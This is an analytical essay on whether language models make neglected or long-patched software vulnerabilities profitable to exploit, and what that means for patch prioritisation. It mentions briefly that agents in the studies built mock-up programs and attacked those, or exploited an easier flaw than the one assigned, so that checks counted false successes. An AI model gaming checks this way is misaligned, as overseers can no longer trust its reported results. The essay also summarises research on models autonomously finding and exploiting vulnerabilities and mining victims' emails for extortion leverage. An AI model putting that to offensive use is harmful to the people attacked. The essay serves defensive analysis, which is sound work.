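# Do language models make old, impractical software vulnerabilities worth exploiting, and what does that change for patching?

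## Vulnerabilities, patches and how defenders rank them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make it do what its owner did not intend, such as handing over private data or running an intruder's commands. Software makers release patches to fix these flaws, and every organisation that runs the software then has to install them. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of publicly recorded vulnerabilities, so defenders install some patches within days and leave others for months or never install them, depending on how likely and how damaging an attack seems.

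Attackers hold back partly because of cost. Building an exploit has usually taken skilled labour, and attackers have little reason to start if they expect to spend more than they will gain. A known vulnerability is impractical when exploiting it would not be profitable, even if it looks serious on paper. Language models, AI systems that generate text and code, can now do some of the labour. If they make it cheap enough, vulnerabilities that defenders have neglected for years without harm could become worth attacking.

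### From discovery to installed patch

An engineer at the software's maker, an outside researcher or an attacker may be the first to find a vulnerability. A researcher will normally tell the maker in private and allow time for a fix. The flaw then gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and the maker releases a patch, ideally no later than the CVE entry. For example, the entry for CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in the SupportCandy plugin for WordPress websites, appeared on 2 May 2023, and version 3.1.5 of the plugin contained the fix. Each website's owner then had to install the update. The time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system is called the patch gap. It may last a day, or indefinitely if the owner never updates.

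A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds or exploits before the software's maker knows of it, so no patch exists. An N-day has been disclosed and patched by the maker but remains on systems that lack the patch. N is the number of days since disclosure. Disclosure helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can study a patch to learn what it repairs. Microsoft notes that many security researchers analyse its updates on the day of release and write exploit code to test their own protections.

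VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), from a company that tracks attacks, counts 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE entry came out. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, put that share at 23.43% for the first half of 2026 and found that the median time from the CVE entry to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80. The entry date only approximates when defenders learn of a flaw, so these percentages are not exact counts of zero-days. They suggest that about three quarters of newly exploited vulnerabilities were already public when attackers first used them, and that a prompt patch, where one existed, would have helped in those cases. Defenders sometimes have very little time to patch. Nik Kale, a security engineer writing in VentureBeat, cites a flaw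 in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that attackers used 20 hours after its disclosure.

### Why organisations cannot patch everything at once

Installing a patch on one laptop takes minutes, but a company with thousands of machines first has to know which of them run the affected program, and many companies keep no reliable inventory. It then has to test the patch against its other software, because an update can break systems such as payroll. Many firms permit changes only in fixed windows. Kale names two more obstacles: old programs that depend on the unpatched version, and the risk that staff cannot undo a failed update. Some flaws have no patch, so someone has to change settings by hand. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout says the pressure on firms has moved from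 whether they can patch eventually to whether they can absorb a much faster flow of fixes "without breaking the business".

The number of new vulnerabilities is growing. More than 48,000 came to light in 2025, according to the same article. The security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 new ones with high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40.

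Organisations are slow to fix vulnerabilities even when attackers are known to have used them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that, across more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, only 26% of the catalog's vulnerabilities were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11. These delays matter because exploited vulnerabilities were the way in for 31% of breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that they had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19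 years.

Defenders seem to be falling behind because they have more vulnerabilities to fix, not because they work more slowly. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion remediation records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts instances, meaning one vulnerability on one system. Four weeks after CISA added a vulnerability to its catalog, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, against 27% in 2024. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. (Verizon's 43 days is far longer, presumably because its clock stops only when an organisation has fixed a vulnerability everywhere.) Meanwhile, the number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. That count would also rise if Qualys scanned more machines, and Qualys sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends. Still,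 Verizon's figures on separate measures support the same conclusion.

So defenders have to choose which vulnerabilities to work on. *Ties at the Top* (2026) treats this as a question of which CVEs analysts should examine when they only have time for a fixed number. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), Mell of the US standards institute NIST and Spring of CISA cite research that companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month and that attackers have exploited about 5% of all vulnerabilities. There would be little to worry about if the 16% always included the 5%, but nobody can tell in advance whether it does.

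### Four aids to ranking

How bad would a successful attack be, and what would the attacker need? For this defenders turn to the severity score, a number from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database, NVD, gives the bands for current versions: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification from the non-profit body that owns the system, derives the base score from two groups of metrics. Impact metrics describe the harm to the vulnerable system and to others connected with it. Exploitability metrics describe the conditions of the attack:

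- attack vector: whether an attacker can strike across a network or needs local or physical access
- attack complexity: whether the attacker must get past protections that exist to make exploitation harder
- attack requirements: whether success depends on circumstances such as winning a race in timing
- privileges required: what access the attacker must already hold
- user interaction: whether some other person has to take part, for example by opening a file

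Attack complexity has two values. "Low" means that the attacker can expect repeatable success without circumventing any defence specific to the target. "High" means that the attack must defeat a built-in protection or obtain a secret that differs from target to target. Under the specification, scorers ignore how much time or how many attempts an attacker would need, and assume that the attacker already knows everything about the flaw. A vulnerability that took an expert months to turn into an exploit can therefore have the same rating as one that took an afternoon.

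The base score also assumes a reasonable worst case. Users can adjust it for their own systems and for signs of real attacks, but makers and databases typically publish base scores, and researchers disagree about how consistently people assign them. FIRST itself warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, as does guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare.

Software makers assign exploitability labels to indicate how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited. Microsoft gives each vulnerability in its monthly updates one of four labels: "exploitation detected", "more likely", "less likely" or "unlikely". It bases the label on current attacks against that type of flaw in that product, and on the cost and reliability of building a working exploit. Of the four aids, this is the only one whose maker names the cost of an exploit as an input. Microsoft corrects a label only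 during the first month after release, reasoning that most customers have made their decisions by then. The label on a two-year-old N-day therefore reflects an estimate of exploit cost made about two years ago.

Defenders check the KEV catalog to learn whether attackers have already used a vulnerability. CISA adds a vulnerability only if it has a CVE number, matters to systems of the US government or critical infrastructure, and has some available remedy. US agencies must then fix it by a deadline. Vulnerabilities normally stay in the catalog once added, and it held more than 1,500 entries in February 2026. The catalog does not rank its entries, and a vulnerability's absence from it is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those had reached CISA's catalog.

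The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), another FIRST project, gives every published CVE a daily probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model computes the probability from features such as the availability of exploit code, the vendor, the type of weakness and the amount of online discussion. The model is trained on records of past attacks but does not use them as inputs to the daily forecast. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that when the developers tried including them, the model rated every vulnerability without a recorded attack as very unlikely to be attacked. Defenders who have evidence of exploitation should therefore follow it instead of the forecast. EPSS does not estimate how much harm an attack would do.

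The aids can lead to different priorities. Kale gives the example of a flaw in Docker, software for running programs in isolated containers, with a severity score of 8.8 and a history of exploitation. A defender who sorts by severity alone will fix it after a flaw scored 9.8 that attackers may never use.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers have exploited

Estimates of the share of CVEs ever exploited depend on the sources used. CISA's catalog held 1,228 of roughly 260,000 CVEs in December 2024, or 0.5%, but its scope is narrow. VulnCheck's list draws on many more sources and contains 4,599 vulnerabilities, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Adding the roughly 48,000 CVEs of 2025 to the 260,000 gives a share of about 1.5%. This is the most recent figure based on documented cases, and it is slightly too high because it leaves out the CVEs of 2026. Garrity's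 often-repeated 1.4% is a different ratio, the number of vulnerabilities newly found to be exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same months. That ratio was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen mainly because the number of CVEs has grown quickly.

Mell and Spring estimate the share instead of counting cases. They take a vulnerability's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day window since publication and combine the scores:

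probability of past exploitation ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that a window passed without observed exploitation, and the product is the chance that all of them did. For the SupportCandy flaw the score was zero for the first three windows, peaked at 0.16 in January 2024 and then settled near 0.05. No single month looked alarming, but over 20 windows the formula gives 0.70. Summing such probabilities over all CVEs gives the number that one should expect attackers to have exploited. Mell and Spring did this for 16 January 2025:

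| CVEs published since | Number of CVEs | Expected exploited | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
| the start of the list | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

Older vulnerabilities have had more time to attract an attack, which explains part of the rise. Mell and Spring also cite a finding that 66% of exploits target vulnerabilities at least five years old. But the rows for older vulnerabilities rely on earlier, less accurate versions of EPSS with many scores missing, and small errors add up in this formula. A vulnerability that scores 0.01 every month for three years ends at 0.30, even if no one ever attacked it. Mell and Spring call the result a lower bound because EPSS underrates vulnerabilities with a history of attack, but they acknowledge that its margin of error is unknown.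 The 4.7% is close to the 5% from earlier research, and CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that set up the KEV catalog, gave a figure below 4%. A fair estimate for now is between 1.5% and 5%, though unseen attacks would make the true share higher.

### Why a vulnerability goes unexploited

Mell and Spring also point out that a recorded attack proves that attackers found the vulnerability useful, built a working exploit and could reach the flaw on real systems, and that security products could detect the attack. Attackers who have a working tool also tend to keep using it. Conversely, a vulnerability may have no attack on record because it is hard to exploit or because exploiting it gains an attacker little. Few people may run the software, or those who do may keep it out of attackers' reach. Attackers may have ignored the vulnerability because they already had working tools for other flaws.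 Or someone may have exploited it without being noticed.

None of the four aids separates these reasons. Microsoft's label "Exploitation less likely" covers vulnerabilities that are difficult to write exploit code for and belong to a type Microsoft has not recently seen attacked. An administrator cannot tell from the label whether attackers tried that type and gave up or never tried it. EPSS gives a single probability, so a score of 0.01 could describe a nearly impossible exploit or an easy one in a program with 200 users. A vulnerability could be absent from the KEV catalog for any of the five reasons. The severity score includes some technical obstacles, but FIRST excludes the number of affected customers and the money at stake from it.

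If exploitation becomes cheaper, some of these reasons may stop protecting anyone. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, since much of it is a matter of skilled hours. Rarity could also protect less, because an attacker can recover the cost of a cheaper exploit from fewer victims, though how few depends on what each victim is worth. Neglect might end simply because looking takes less effort. Where a successful attack yields nothing, a cheaper exploit makes no difference. Defenders cannot sort their backlog by these reasons using their current scores and labels, so working out which reasons still hold requires evidence of what exploitation costs with the new tools and what attackers do with them.

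## The 2025 argument that language models make small targets worth attacking

Long before language models could write code, researchers who study the economics of cybercrime could explain why attackers neglect so many vulnerabilities. Around 2010, close to two billion people were using the internet, many of them without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in a given year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examined why in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper he presented at a workshop in June 2010.

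### Why most possible attacks never happen

Some attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news story about Herley's talk, gives the example of phishing, where an attacker who already has the equipment pays almost nothing extra to send ten million emails instead of five million. Herley calls such attacks scalable. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to earn much more from each. The attacker therefore has to pick victims of well above average value and be able to recognise them from outside. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who is after money has reason to ignore nearly everybody.

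*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on average across all of them. An attacker who knows the name of a person's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) Herley put the condition as an inequality:

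E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failures. C is the full cost, which includes finding suitable victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Herley thinks turning access into money is much harder than people assume. Thieves could steal bank passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them. A thief therefore needed a money mule, a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form that the bank cannot recall, and each mule could be used for only one or two transactions. Stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Hijacked computers also earned little. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made $2.7 million.

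Profitable victims are hard to find because they are rare. If one target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover costs, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without. Most profitable targets are not attacked because attackers can't identify them cheaply enough.

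### Attackers who keep using what works

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, applied this kind of reasoning to known vulnerabilities. Earlier research had found that attackers on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then in public databases. Allodi and his co-authors suggest that attackers avoid work they do not need to do. Building an exploit has a large fixed cost, and running it afterwards costs very little. An attacker who already has a working exploit gains from a second one only on machines that the old one cannot reach. In their model, attackers put off building the new exploit as long as

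C > r × M × δ / (λ + δ)

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, M is the number of additional machines it would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Faster patching makes the right-hand side smaller, so attackers wait longer. If the new exploit works only on machines that the old one already covers, M is zero and building it never pays.

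The model predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and take up new ones slowly. Allodi and colleagues tested this on more than two million records of paired attacks that the security company Symantec collected from over a million computers across up to three years. The predictions mostly held. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. However, the statistical model accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit, and a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern. A language model that does skilled work would help attackers whether they lack skill or want to avoid effort, so it matters little here which explanation is right.

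The one clear exception is version 7 of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old browser. Attackers used two different vulnerabilities in it, although the model predicts they would stop at one. The code for the second exploit was a slight rearrangement of the code for the first, so it cost almost nothing to develop. This is only one pair of vulnerabilities, but it fits the model, in which attackers adopt a new exploit sooner when it costs less. If the cost is zero, the model reduces to the older assumption that attackers will use any available vulnerability, which is the basis for the advice to fix every severe flaw.

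### The value formula

In May 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University argued that language models would upset these calculations. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that attackers have had to choose between going deep, with great effort against one valuable target, and going wide, with one crude attack against millions. They confine themselves to criminals who want money, on the grounds that states already have all the resources they need. For such attackers they adapt a formula from earlier work on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays:

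value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit)

The formula explains why attackers neglect the "long tail", the many programs and devices with few users each. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, because understanding a program well enough to find a flaw takes work however few people use it.

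A language model could change every term. It lowers the cost by reading code that no expert has had a reason to read. It increases the total number of victims by letting one attacker work through many small programs. And it can raise the profit per exploit by examining what each victim has and tailoring the attack to it, which was too laborious to do for thousands of people. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, made a similar case about cost in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published in March 2026. He argues that unglamorous software had been safe partly because of "a scarcity of elite attention", and that models have made such attention cheap.

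Setting the value to zero gives the number of victims at which an attacker breaks even:

break-even number = cost ÷ profit per exploit

Carlini and his co-authors estimate that an attacker who spends $1,000 up front needs at least several thousand users to expect any profit, which implies that the attacker earns well under a dollar per user on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an attacker's profit depends on cost. Suppose 800 businesses run a booking program and an exploit works on a quarter of them, or 200. If the attacker takes an average of $50 from each victim and spends $20 per victim on handling, the profit is $30 per victim.

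| Invented example | Exploit built by hand | Exploit built with a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the exploit | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Profit from 200 victims at $30 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Value of the attack | −$9,000 | +$4,500 |
| Victims needed to break even | 500 | 50 |

The program, its users and the flaw are the same in both columns. The change in cost alone has made it worth exploiting a flaw that the program's owners could once safely ignore.

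### Two hundred browser extensions

To find out how close this was, Carlini and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on Chrome browser extensions, small add-on programs that often have very few users. They took 200 at random from the leading extensions in 18 categories of Google's store, keeping only those with fewer than 1,000 users and less than 500 KB of code. The model read each one and reported any suspected vulnerabilities.

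It flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, or 35%, three of them high severity and 16 medium. Reports of the more serious kinds of vulnerability were less reliable, with 3 of 13 confirmed, compared with 16 of 41 for the others. Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension, about $14 per confirmed vulnerability and $90 per high-severity one.

Even at those low prices, the researchers judged that an attack of this kind was very unlikely to pay. Their benchmark was the average reward of $501 that companies with millions of users paid outside researchers for a flaw of the same type. A flaw in an extension with a few hundred users must be worth far less. If its value shrank in proportion to the number of users, $501 for a million users would become 50 cents for a thousand, and the $90 would have to fall about 180-fold for the attack to break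 even. That is only a rough guide, because a company's reward differs from what a criminal could earn. But the researchers cite price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold over three years for a given level of model performance, and they expected such attacks to become profitable soon.

The $270 also leaves out the hours people spent checking the model's findings, because the model used then could not build exploits to prove them. The test showed that a model could find simple flaws in neglected programs cheaply, but it did not measure the cost of turning a flaw into a working exploit or what anyone would earn from one.

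The 2025 paper argued for looking at unpopular software partly because models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. That premise no longer holds. By April 2026, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, the browser maker Mozilla was attributing 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and rated 180 of them as high severity. A model that can find flaws in Firefox should have little trouble with an obscure extension. But attackers who can reach popular programs may have less reason to attack obscure ones, and exploits for the most valuable targets still seem to sell for high prices. A broker called Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for zero-days on the iPhone.

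### More money from each victim

The other half of the 2025 argument concerns profit per exploit. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of everyone, although a given victim might pay more to protect something other than the locked files. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find something more valuable in a person's data, mainly using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

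A cheap model found over 600 passwords in the emails, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the model cost between $60 and $100. A more capable model worked out from one man's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, but running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, a model went through a million images from the web at about one cent each and found 12 with real private financial information, at a cost of more than $800 per useful image. The researchers concluded that these uses were also still too expensive to spread widely, but would not remain so. That November, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Carlini wrote that almost everyone has something that would make them pay, and that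 a model with access to their computer can find it.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that a complete run of its prototype used about 70 cents' worth of computation at the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper argues that this low cost would make smaller victims, "once deemed unprofitable", worth extorting. It also reports that average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025 and that gangs preferred prominent targets. The 70 cents covers only the model, not finding the victim, bargaining or moving the money, which Herley saw as the expensive parts.

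### From little-known programs to long-known flaws

The 2025 paper is mostly about software that nobody has studied. But most of a defender's backlog consists of N-days, and the formula needs adjusting before it applies to them.

An N-day attacker starts with a public flaw, so the remaining cost is building an exploit. The extension test measured the cost of finding flaws and left out the cost of building exploits. The later measurements bear on whether language models have made exploits for published vulnerabilities cheap.

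Another difference is that the number of affected systems shrinks after a patch comes out. Allodi and colleagues assume that a constant fraction of the remaining systems is patched in each period, and cite evidence that reaching 90% may take more than six months. Suppose, as a further invented example, that it takes exactly six months and that a popular program has 100,000 vulnerable installations when the patch comes out. About 10,000 are left after six months and 1,000 after a year. An old flaw in a popular program therefore comes to resemble a new flaw in an obscure one. Both have a few scattered victims who are each worth little, so the argument about the long tail applies to both.

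With the earlier invented figures, a hand-built exploit needs 500 victims to pay off. It works on a quarter of vulnerable systems, so at least 2,000 must still be unpatched, and the number falls below that about ten months after the patch. An exploit built with a model needs only 50 victims, or 200 unpatched systems, so it pays off until about sixteen months after the patch. Each tenfold fall in cost extends the period by the time it takes 90% of owners to patch. In practice, the number of unpatched systems probably falls more slowly over time, because some owners never patch. An exploit cheap enough to pay off on those owners' systems alone would remain worth building for as long as the systems stayed online.

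How much a cheaper exploit changes depends on why the vulnerability was impractical:

| Why exploiting it has not paid | Term of the formula | Effect of cheaper exploit development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the exploit takes long, expert work | Cost | Large, if models can do that work |
| Few unpatched systems remain, or few ever existed | Number affected | Fewer victims can repay the cost |
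| Attackers already reach the same systems with another exploit | Number affected, since few victims are new | Small, until defenders block the old exploit |
| Each victim needs separate work | Profit per exploit | None, unless models also do the work on each victim |
| A successful attack yields nothing of value | Profit per exploit | None |

A single vulnerability can belong in several rows, in which case a cheaper exploit may remove one obstacle and leave another.

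### The costs that remain

Herley's inequality shows the most serious weakness in the 2025 argument, which is that exploit development is only one part of C. In the invented example, the attacker spent $20 on handling each victim. If that rose to $50, the profit per victim would be zero, and even a free exploit would earn nothing, however many victims there were. Carlini's formula allows for this, because profit per exploit is what remains after such expenses, but it is easy to misread the formula as if only the last term mattered.

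Models can also do some of the handling, such as reading the victim's files, writing the messages and working in the victim's language. The Enron results support this only for reading files. An attacker whose model writes a persuasive demand still needs money mules, or whatever has replaced them, to collect a payment that nobody can reverse. The attacker also still has to choose victims. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) showed that as good targets become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably go after drops dramatically. A model that inspects each candidate for a few cents would make this much less of a problem, but only where it can tell from outside who would pay.

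Criminals can also choose other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues treat the price of an exploit as depending partly on its substitutes, and note that stolen passwords, deception or a well-known flaw may do the same job for less. On this view, cheaper exploits matter only once they cost less than the alternatives. That may be happening, since Verizon found that exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as a way into organisations in 2025. That finding doesn't show whether the attackers were also moving to smaller targets, a question the record of 2026 can help to answer.

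The 2025 formula also omits the risk of arrest, which Pesoli and his co-authors count as part of the price. A cheaper exploit doesn't shorten a prison sentence. If the risk grows with every victim who complains to the police, it works like the handling cost, and an attacker who replaces one rich victim with a hundred poor ones may be worse off. The omission matters less for attackers beyond the reach of their victims' police, who can largely ignore the risk.

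### False alarms and cheaper defence

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models' mistakes hurt attackers less than they hurt most users. If a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. A defender who acts on a false report wastes an engineer's time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further, arguing that even low success rates can be profitable because attackers can make attempts on a massive scale while model prices fall.

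The extension test fits this poorly, since 65% of the reports were wrong and people had to find out which. Pesoli's paper gives a way to count that labour, by adding the cost of checking every report to the cost of producing it and dividing by the number of reports that prove real. If checking took one hour per report at $100 an hour, for illustration, the total cost would rise from $270 to $5,670, and the cost per confirmed vulnerability from $14 to about $300. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) writes that the difficulty now is "assessing which ones are real", and that attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders.

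There are two replies to the concern about false alarms. A model that can build and run an exploit can check its own findings, because the exploit either works or fails. Carlini and his co-authors expected the cost of false alarms to approach zero for this reason. For N-days, the software's maker has already confirmed that the flaw exists, so the attacker only has to learn whether an attempt at an exploit works.

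At that point the low cost of failed attempts starts to matter more than accuracy. In *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 commentary on the 2025 formula, Vauda argues that the number of attempts an attacker can afford now matters more than the choice of target. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. Vauda cites a search that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD after about 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview, for under $20,000, or about $20 a run. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost about $2,000. But he warns that real attempts are not independent, and that repetition will not help if the model cannot do one of an attack's several steps.

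Defenders can buy the same models, and Pesoli and colleagues think the main near-term effect will be on defense. Maintainers will need less work to find flaws, prove that they matter and draft fixes, so the main limit will be their time to review and release the fixes. Mozilla had the staff to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, but developers of little-used software don't have that capacity. When Carlini and his co-authors wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, only one replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

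This advantage is even smaller for N-days, because the vendor has already found the flaw and written the fix. Better vulnerability discovery doesn't help an administrator who knows about the flaw and is waiting for a maintenance window, although a model that could test whether the update breaks the payroll system might help.

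## What it cost models to exploit published vulnerabilities, 2024 to January 2026

Academic researchers put a first price on building exploits for N-days in April 2024, a year before the browser-extension test.

### GPT-4 and fifteen vulnerabilities

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten language models on 15 published vulnerabilities in open-source software, eight of them rated high or critical in severity. Each model worked as an agent that could use a web browser, a terminal, a code editor and web search. The agent received the CVE description and had five tries at each vulnerability on a test copy of the software. The researchers judged by hand whether it had succeeded. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities at least once and succeeded in 40% of individual runs. The other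 nine models exploited none of them.

Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one vulnerability, or 7%. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them, so the description seems to have helped with more than finding the flaw.

An average run cost $3.52 at OpenAI's prices. Since 40% of runs succeeded, Fang and colleagues calculated a cost of $8.80 per successful exploit. They compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and warned that the human figure was only a rough estimate.

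The security researcher Chris Rohlf doubted that GPT-4 had worked out the exploits itself. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. The agent could search the web, so it could have copied them. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it one of the descriptions without web access. He also objected to the sample size and to the lack of published code, prompts or model output, which meant nobody could check how much the agent had copied. (OpenAI had asked the researchers not to publish the prompts.) Copying would explain why the description helped so much, because an agent that knows which vulnerability to look for can search for its exploit.

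Rohlf's objection weakens the claim about GPT-4's ability more than the $8.80 price, since an attacker doesn't care whether an exploit is original. But lack of skill was never what made a vulnerability with a short public exploit impractical to attack. The $8.80 is roughly what it cost in 2024 to look up a simple exploit, adapt it and run it.

### Forty vulnerabilities, then 841

Fang and several of his co-authors soon helped to build a harder test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). It contains 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, all published within six weeks in 2024. Each application runs in isolation, with a program that checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. Three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, had five attempts at each task, with and without the CVE description.

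The paper's introduction gives a best success rate of 13% for agents that had the description, but its results section gives 25% for those agents and 13% for agents without it. The lower figure is probably right, because *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores on the benchmark, lists 12.5% with the description and 10% without. Either way, GPT-4o did far worse on this benchmark than GPT-4 had done on the 15 vulnerabilities of 2024. Each GPT-4o attempt cost between $0.60 and $1.70.

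Automatic checkers could also accept an attack on the wrong flaw. One agent broke into a payroll program through an easier flaw than the one in the description, and the checker counted this as a success. That would suit an attacker, but it is little help in estimating the price of exploiting a particular published vulnerability.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded that people took 5 to 24 hours to set up one application and reproduce its exploit. At the $50 an hour that Fang's team assumed, that would cost $250 to $1,200. This is a better benchmark than the half-hour estimate because people actually did the work, though they spent some of those hours installing software.

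The low scores are now out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the first version of CVE-Bench. Auditors found faults in that version's grading, which its maintainers have since revised, so the 90% may be somewhat high, but grading alone can't explain so large a gap from the earlier scores.

The largest of these experiments appeared in September 2025 in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted test data for security tools, so they built CVE-GENIE, a system that takes a CVE entry, installs the vulnerable version of the program, writes an exploit and writes a second program to check that the exploit works. They ran it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of the two OpenAI models it used, o3 and o4-mini. The models received the description,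 the source code and any patch, security advisory or public proof of concept (a short demonstration that triggers the flaw). CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of the 841 CVEs (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

Much of the system is designed to prevent false successes. When a program would not install, a model would sometimes build a mock-up of it and attack that instead, so separate models reviewed each stage of the work. On 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced reliably, removing these reviewers cut successes to eight and made false reproductions more common. A single agent running o3 with the same tools reproduced none.

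CVE-GENIE also gives a partial answer to Rohlf, because about half of the 841 CVEs had no proof of concept in their advisories. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, it reproduced 56% of the CVEs with a public proof of concept and 43% of those without. Ullah and colleagues also state that 231 of their 428 successes had no proof of concept, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. A public exploit helped, but the system often succeeded without one. Given only the description, it still reproduced 9 of the 15 reliable CVEs within three tries.

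CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the CVEs in code libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. It could not operate a graphical interface, so it could not reproduce many web flaws. About four in ten of the runs that exceeded their budget got stuck while installing the program, before work on the exploit began.

### Heelan's experiment

By January 2026, models had been tested on a harder kind of exploit. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan's own AI agent had found the flaw, and there was no published exploit for the models to copy. According to *Anamnesis*, the project's public description, the agents started with a bug report and an input that triggered the flaw, much like an N-day attacker who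 knows what is wrong but has no exploit.

Heelan set up six scenarios with different goals for the exploit and different active protections, including several that modern systems use to make such flaws harder to exploit. An automatic check tested whether each exploit let the program do something it normally couldn't, such as open a network connection. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

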